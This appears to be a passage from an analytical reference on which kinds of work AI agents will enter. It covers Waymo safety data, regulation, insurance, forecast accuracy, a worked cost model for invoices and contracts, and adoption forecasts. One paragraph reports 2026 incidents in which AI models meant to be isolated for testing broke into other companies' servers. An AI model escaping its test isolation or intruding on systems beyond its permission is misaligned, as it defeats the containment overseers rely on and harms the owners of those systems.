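Robotaxis are the clearest case so far of AI doing high-consequence work without a person in the driver's seat, which is evidence against the claim that danger keeps AI out for good. The timing fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Waymo took about a decade to get from first tests to a public service, and more than five further years to reach one in every ten thousand miles driven. Driving is therefore a delayed domain, though doubling every year closes such gaps quickly.

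### How safe are the cars?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The reduction is

1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ Waymo's miles) ÷ (human drivers' crashes ÷ human drivers' miles)

If people have four injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.72, the reduction is 82%. The human rate is the difficult one to measure. Waymo takes it from police reports in the cities where it operates and adjusts it to the kinds of road its cars use, since some streets have more crashes. It also raises the human rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, which the government estimates are about a third of those with injuries. Some correction is fair because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but a larger correction makes Waymo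 look better. Waymo counts all its crashes, including those that other drivers caused.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury claims over 25 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo employees helped write the study, but insurers have good reason to get such numbers right.

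Traffic deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans have about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that Waymo had driven 170 million miles. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect record over that distance would show only that the death rate is below about 1.8 per 100 million miles. Waymo would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than people, and it has probably driven about that far by now. But its cars have been in fatal crashes that other drivers seem to have caused, so the count of all deaths is not zero.

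The crash figures also leave out mistakes that hurt nobody, and these have caused Waymo the most trouble. In May 2026 its cars drove into closed construction lanes on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides, changed the software, filed a recall and resumed the rides. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November. On 6 November one of them tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the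 problem.

The school bus recall suggests how hard that is to show. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, and Waymo's cars had driven past some. The company updated its whole fleet by 17 November 2025. A year later the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo can update every car overnight, but in both of these cases the update did not fix the problem. That is a difficulty for people who expect agents to spread quickly because one lesson can reach every copy overnight.

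### Driverless lorries

Lorries should be an easier market. Most of their miles are on freeways, which have no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the gain per vehicle is larger. American rules let a lorry driver drive for 11 hours before a long rest, so a thousand-mile trip takes one driver two days, and a driverless lorry could do it in under 20 hours.

Aurora, founded by veterans of the Google, Tesla and Uber projects, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the cab because the lorry's manufacturer asked for one. Drivers of stopped lorries must also set out warning triangles, but a driverless lorry has nobody to do this. The federal regulator rejected Aurora's first request for an exemption, then in October 2025 allowed flashing lights on the cab instead.

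California banned driverless heavy lorries, even for testing, until new rules opened its roads to them in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Texas had long allowed them, so the two states make a fair natural experiment. The ban delayed lorries in California and sent the industry to Texas, where it is still small. This supports the view that AI will spread slowly in dangerous work, but mostly because proving that a 40-ton vehicle is safe takes a long time even where the law is permissive. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes is a bad sign for lorries, because they can't avoid freeways by keeping to city streets.

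### Rules for single tasks

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI in medicine one task at a time. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Companies there may not offer it, and therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions, though they can use it for notes and scheduling. Nevada passed a similar ban. Utah instead set rules for mental health chatbots on disclosure and the use of patients' data.

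These bans may do less than they appear to, because they apply to products sold as therapy and people can still talk about their problems to a general chatbot. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over its chatbot, partly for giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Banning therapy products could push patients towards general chatbots.

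Utah has also gone further than other states in letting AI make a medical decision. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. Addictive drugs are excluded, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If all 250 are correct, the error rate is probably below about 1.2% by the 3/n rule. A 1.2% error rate would be alarming for new diagnoses but is more tolerable for renewing a blood pressure pill that the patient already takes. The pilot keeps D small so that a modest amount of evidence about p is enough, which is a sensible way to open a dangerous field.

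The European Union's AI Act regulates whole categories of use. It requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants and those inside medical devices. The original deadlines were August 2026 for most such uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. This uncertainty can hold back a hospital as much as a strict rule would, because the hospital can't yet know what compliance will cost.

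Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional exclusions for losses caused by generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI. A small firm that loses its cover has to bear all of D itself, so these exclusions could keep agents out of small businesses that regulators have never considered. But other insurers have begun selling policies for AI errors, and they will learn what the errors cost. Insurers could price cover for robotaxis because Waymo had claims data from millions of miles of driving, but nobody has comparable data on agents that do accounts.

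### Could one accident close a domain?

American utilities had largely stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, though many people believe the accident stopped construction. Driverless cars have had serious accidents as well. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its driverless car business in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the Cruise car trapped her underneath. Hawkins (2023) reports that California suspended Cruise's permit immediately. The regulator also accused Cruise of holding back video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion.

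Each accident ended one company's programme, but Waymo kept expanding in both states. The domain stayed open largely because regulators license these cars company by company. By contrast, the new safety rules after Three Mile Island applied to every American reactor under construction. Regulators have also learned to restrict the cars in smaller steps. When Waymo lost access to freeways in November 2026, it went on carrying passengers on city streets the same day. Under California's April 2026 rules, police can cite the company for a car's traffic violations and emergency officials can order its cars out of an area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. None of these accidents killed many people at once, though. Regulators fear blame, so a crash with a bus full of children could produce a much harsher response.

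The 2026 incidents involving AI agents are a different kind of warning. In July an OpenAI system that was supposed to be isolated for testing broke into another company's servers, and other developers later disclosed similar intrusions by their own models. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing in September, the chairman argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators from both parties were reluctant to slow development in case China did not (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In November California sued OpenAI, asking a court to order changes in how the company operates and make it give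 up any profits from its risky practices.

The public seems to want much the same thing. After the intrusions, YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61% wanted stricter rules on testing, while only 24% favoured leaving it to the industry. The incidents may not have changed many minds, since nearly eight in ten American voters already called AI regulation urgent in May, before the first intrusion (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

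None of these responses has closed a field of work to agents, and American firms' use of AI kept rising through the autumn. That mildly supports the view that agents will enter most domains. But the House bill shows how an accident could stop agents more widely than California could stop driverless cars. Thousands of firms in unrelated industries rely on the same few models. If the government shut one down after an intrusion, insurance offices, law firms and hospitals would lose their agents on the same day, even where the agents had worked safely. Firms could switch to another supplier's model within weeks, unless the restriction covered every model of similar ability, as the rules after Three Mile Island covered every reactor.

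## Forecasting which work AI agents will enter

A forecaster can roughly estimate most of the things that decide whether AI agents enter a kind of work, such as pay, volume, error rates and the cost of checking. One exception is political, since nobody can predict when an accident might turn a government against a whole generation of AI models. The accuracy of earlier technology forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust the resulting forecast.

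### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), eight experts scored each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a baffling failure), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45% were accurate by this standard, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). The futurist Andy Hines, surprised by the low score, graded the same list himself and got 49%. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, so they were much too confident, even allowing for some vague wording.

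About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but no more than 50% were right in any other field, including transport, health and defence. One of the four worst forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, which Project Plowshare was still testing when the book came out. Some of the failed forecasts described feasible technologies. The economist John Kay notes that automated grocery and department stores were possible but people didn't want them.

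*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were coming true. Experts in a field did no better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that forecasts of where agents will work will be less reliable than forecasts of what agents will be able to do.

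Recent AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, the opposite of Kahn and Wiener's mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, were among those who underestimated AI most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

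Forecasts of AI use had much smaller errors. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, but this is a weak test because whole economies usually change little in 18 months.

"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, though the median forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. In the State of AI Report, an annual review that includes predictions for the following year and grades of past ones, 33 of 69 predictions were fully right. That 48% hit rate is close to Kahn and Wiener's, but the two aren't really comparable, because forecasters can raise their score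 by making safer predictions.

### Seven questions about one task

The adoption condition becomes a forecasting procedure when someone fills in the numbers for a single task. Whole occupations are too broad, since the same lawyer may review leases in the morning and question a witness in the afternoon. The questions are:

1. How much does it cost to have a person do one unit of the work?
2. How much do the agent and the checking cost?
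3. How many more errors than a person's get past the check, and how much damage does each one do?
4. How much does it cost each year to fit the agent into the work?
5. How many units share that cost?
6. Is another method cheaper, such as ordinary software or a person using the same AI?
7. Who can refuse, and would they gain anything by agreeing?

The first two answers give the gain per unit:

g = W − c − k − rW

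Here W is the cost of having a person do the unit, c is the cost of computing, k is the cost of checking, and r is the share of the agent's work that a person has to reject and redo. As before, the use pays if g − pD > F/q. Because p counts only errors beyond those a person would make, pD is negative when an agent makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, and the danger of the work is then a reason to use the agent.

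Computing is now the least important of these costs. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while agents built on models that are now old cost between $0.94 and $2.39. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of tasks that researchers pay people to do online. The best model reached 82.5% accuracy for less than $0.25 a task, and a much cheaper one reached 78% for $0.03.

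*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI, collected professional tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average. Reviewing a result took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86. Suppose the expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. If computing is nearly free, this saves time on average whenever the share of acceptable results exceeds the ratio of reviewing time to working time, about 26%. The best model at the time matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. If all of those results had been acceptable, the expert would have saved about a fifth of the time. However, the tasks came with complete instructions, which somebody at work would have to write.

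Redoing an agent's work can take more time or money than the agent saved. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial modelling, human experts took 18.3 hours per task and agents took less than one, but the agents' faults were often so hard to fix that starting again was quicker. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, notes that a cheaper agent can raise the total cost if people have to redo more of its work.

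*From Hype to ROI* (2026) proposes a similar cost formula for security teams, but assumes that people catch and redo every wrong answer. This simplifies the arithmetic but sets pD to zero, which leaves out the main cost in high-consequence work.

### How much work is worth automating?

The best estimates of F/q come from computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues identified 414 tasks in American businesses that such software might do. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years, and compared that cost with the pay it would save.

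*Beyond AI Exposure* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye takes about 6% of their time, so a perfect system would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. Across the economy, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks goes to work that firms would find worthwhile to automate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* puts the technically feasible share at 80% and attributes the gap to the cost of adapting a system to each business.

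Even when the researchers assumed free data, free computing and very little engineering, the share worth automating rose only to 49%, because so many firms do only a little of each task. One system serving the whole country would have raised it to 88%. The researchers doubted that this would happen soon, since a supplier would have to win over thousands of separate firms, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound scans.

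*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Its estimate for a firm acting alone is lower, at 10.8% of pay for vision tasks, but the two models differ too much for this to show a trend. The estimate rises to 96.7% when all the firms in a narrow industry group share one system.

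Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice because the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive. Their results support this only for firms acting alone. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for tasks that account for 95.8% of pay for vision work. People keep part of the work mainly where the volume is too small to cover the cost of the last few points or the work is unusually varied. In the model, automation takes over nearly all the image work of airport security screeners but less than half of zoologists', because a zoologist may have to distinguish 250 kinds of animal.

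Both studies assume somebody trains a separate system for each task. An agent built on a general model starts with most of the ability it needs already paid for, so the estimates for firms acting alone are probably too low for office work in 2026. Vision tasks are also only a small part of the economy, accounting for 1.6% of pay in the study by Svanberg and colleagues.

There is good evidence on how often models succeed at written tasks, but no comparable study covers everything agents can do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate 41 models' answers to realistic written tasks in more than 6,000 categories. The workers judged 60% of the answers usable without editing. The share ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair.

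Success rates of this kind poorly predict where agents will be adopted first. Computing and mathematical work scored 55.6%, below average, yet programmers adopted agents before almost anyone else, largely because tests make their work easy to check. Repair work scored best only because the study left out the physical part, which a model can't do.

### An invoice and a contract

The procedure is easiest to follow with two tasks that are both mostly text. All the numbers here are illustrative.

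A company processes 50,000 invoices a year. A clerk who costs $30 an hour spends six minutes on each. With an agent, the clerk spends half a minute checking each invoice and redoes one in 20. One in 500 goes through with an error that a clerk would not have made, such as a double payment, which costs $150 on average to fix.

A law firm drafts 400 non-standard contracts a year, and a lawyer has to sign each one. The lawyer costs $150 an hour and needs six hours to draft a contract. With an agent, the lawyer spends two and a half hours checking each draft and rejects one in five. Using the agent also adds a serious error to one signed contract in 500, and each of these errors costs $100,000. The firm pays $40,000 a year to connect and maintain the agent.

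| Cost per unit | Invoice | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Person does all the work (W) | $3.00 | $900 |
| Computing (c) | $0.10 | $10 |
| Checking (k) | $0.25 | $375 |
| Redoing rejected work (rW) | $0.15 | $180 |
| Expected damage (pD) | $0.30 | $200 |
| Fixed cost (F/q) | $0.80 | $100 |
| Gain from using the agent | $1.40 | $35 |

The invoice agent saves 47% of the cost of the work, and the contract agent saves 4%. The invoice agent would still break even if its error rate rose from one in 500 to one in 88, or if checking took more than three minutes. The contract agent would no longer save money if its error rate rose to one in 425, or if each check took 15 minutes longer.

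The table below gives the gain per contract for other error rates and checking times.

| Checking time | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | $285 | $185 | −$15 |
| 2.5 hours | $135 | $35 | −$165 |
| 3.5 hours | −$15 | −$115 | −$315 |

In practice, a lawyer who checks for longer finds more errors. An extra hour costs $150. If it halves the error rate from one in 250 to one in 500, it saves $200 and is worth doing. A second extra hour that halves the rate again saves only $100, so it isn't worth doing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice, assuming that checking gets steadily harder, and finds that workers can switch abruptly between delegating and not delegating. Two law firms with nearly identical work could therefore both be right to make opposite decisions.

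The company can also estimate its error rate more easily than the law firm can. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 264 invoices without a serious error to be fairly confident that its rate is below one in 88, and it processes that many in two days. The law firm needs almost 1,300 contracts without a serious error to show that its rate is below one in 425, which takes more than three years. Even then, a bad clause may do no harm, and so go unnoticed, until the parties have a dispute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of verification includes the time during which an error stays hidden. By that measure, a contract costs far more to check than an invoice.

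The rule that a lawyer must sign sets a minimum for checking. Without it, the firm could read only one contract in ten, which would cut the average checking cost to $37.50. If serious errors doubled to one in 250 and nothing else changed, the firm would still gain $172.50 a contract, about five times as much as before. It would gain even more if clients bore some of the damage, so the rule protects people whose losses the firm might ignore.

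A cheaper alternative can reverse both results. Suppose ordinary accounting software already handles the 70% of invoices that arrive in a standard format. The agent then saves $2.20 on each of the remaining 15,000, and the $33,000 total doesn't cover its $40,000 fixed cost. Or suppose a lawyer using AI as an assistant can draft a contract in four hours, with no more errors than before. This costs $600, compared with $865 for the agent, including checking, errors and its fixed cost. The law firm would have no reason to let an agent do the drafting, even if its lawyers used AI every day.

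### Eight kinds of work

The forecasts below are this reference's own judgement. Agents have "entered" a kind of work here when they complete more than half of it in the United States without anyone checking every unit. The second date is meant to separate work that agents will reach late from work they may skip.

| Work | By end of 2031 | By end of 2041 | What would reverse the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
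| Customer service by text and phone | 80% | 95% | A legal right to a human, which most customers use |
| Bookkeeping | 75% | 95% | Insurers refuse to cover agents' errors, or ordinary software does the work first |
| Drafting non-standard contracts | 30% | 75% | Insurers cover contracts that no lawyer has read in full |
| Prescribing new treatment | 7% | 45% | Several states allow it and find fewer harmful errors than doctors make |
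| One-off building repair | 3% | 35% | A robot that works in unfamiliar buildings for less than a tradesperson charges |
| Home care | 3% | 30% | A robot that can safely lift and wash a frail person who is willing to let it |
| Court advocacy | 2% | 15% | Courts let agents speak for people who have no lawyer |
| Piloting airliners | 1% | 15% | Years of pilotless cargo flights with a better safety record than crewed ones |

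Customer service has high volume, its mistakes are mostly small and refundable, and one vendor can serve thousands of firms. Bookkeeping has similar advantages, and the work is easy to check because the accounts have to match the bank statement at the end of the month. The main uncertainty is whether agents or ordinary software will do the bookkeeping. If suppliers and customers start exchanging invoices in a form that ordinary software can read, agents will have less work to take over.

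Prescribing includes renewing existing prescriptions and starting new treatments. Renewals of common drugs could pass the halfway mark well before 2041, since Utah already lets a program approve some of them. Starting a new treatment is harder because it depends on a diagnosis, which often requires examining the patient. But doctors write so many prescriptions that a few states could collect good evidence within a year or two, so a delay looks more likely than a permanent skip.

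Replacing airline pilots would save little compared with the cost of a crash. Suppose two pilots cost an airline $1,200 for a two-hour flight, and a crash costs $2 billion in lives and damage. One extra crash in 1.7 million flights would cancel the saving. Showing that the risk was lower than that would take 5 million flights without a crash, or almost seven years for an airline with 2,000 flights a day. Automatic systems already fly most of a typical flight, so the pilots' remaining job is largely to handle what the software can't.

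Refusal to admit agents matters most in court advocacy. Judges and bar associations decide who may speak in court, and a bar association's members would lose work to agents. But many tenants and debtors have no lawyer, and an agent wouldn't have to be very good to represent them better than they represent themselves.

AI's entry into home care and building repair depends mostly on robots. Agents will probably take over the scheduling, estimates and paperwork in both fields within a few years, but the table covers only the care and the repairs. Home care has the lower figure for 2041 because the person receiving care can refuse to have a robot provide it.

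These forecasts are slower than some published ones and faster than others. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will do most written tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time. That is compatible with a 30% chance for contracts, because if an agent fails on 3% of drafts, someone must still read all of them unless the agent can identify the ones it got wrong. The later column roughly matches Narayanan's estimate that the remaining barriers will take a couple of decades to fall. Its dates are far earlier than 2116, the median date AI researchers gave for the full automation of labour, but full automation is a much stricter standard than half the work in eight fields.

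The probabilities are probably less reliable than their precision suggests. Sarma and colleagues note that this field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and they recommend naming in advance the events that should change a forecaster's mind. The last column of the table is an attempt to do that. Judging by Albright's results, the figures for office work are more reliable than those that depend on robots or courts. If predictions of no change are no safer than others, as Wise found, the 1% and 2% entries could easily be too low.

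### Where the procedure is likely to fail

The most common mistake will probably be to treat low volume as permanent. The bakery's $14,000 could never pay for a vision system of its own, but a camera supplier that sold to every bakery could spread the cost over all of them. Even one-off jobs are made up of tasks that are done in high volume. No two roof repairs are alike, but all of them involve climbing, measuring, cutting and fastening. A robot that could do those tasks in general could spread its development cost across every roof in the country. So q should count all the work that one system can do.

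The procedure also compares an agent with a person doing the same task in the same way, so it misses gains from reorganising the work. Applied to American factories in 1900, it would have predicted few electric motors, because the large gains came from new layouts that most owners had not yet tried. Similarly, a law firm could have its lawyers approve a library of standard clauses once, let the agent choose among them, and spend half an hour per contract checking the choice instead of the whole contract. In the worked example, this would raise the gain from $35 to $335 a contract, less the cost of writing the library.

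Forecasters also tend to assume that today's rules will stay in place. Medicare changed its payment rule for remote visits within weeks, and California opened its roads to driverless lorries in 2026 after years of refusing. Rules can tighten just as fast, as when Waymo lost access to California's freeways. It therefore helps to ask who would gain from a rule change and whether they could get it, and to watch for small exceptions that produce evidence. If one state let agents represent tenants in eviction hearings and published the results, forecasters would need to revise their predictions for court advocacy within a year or two, whatever the rules in other states.
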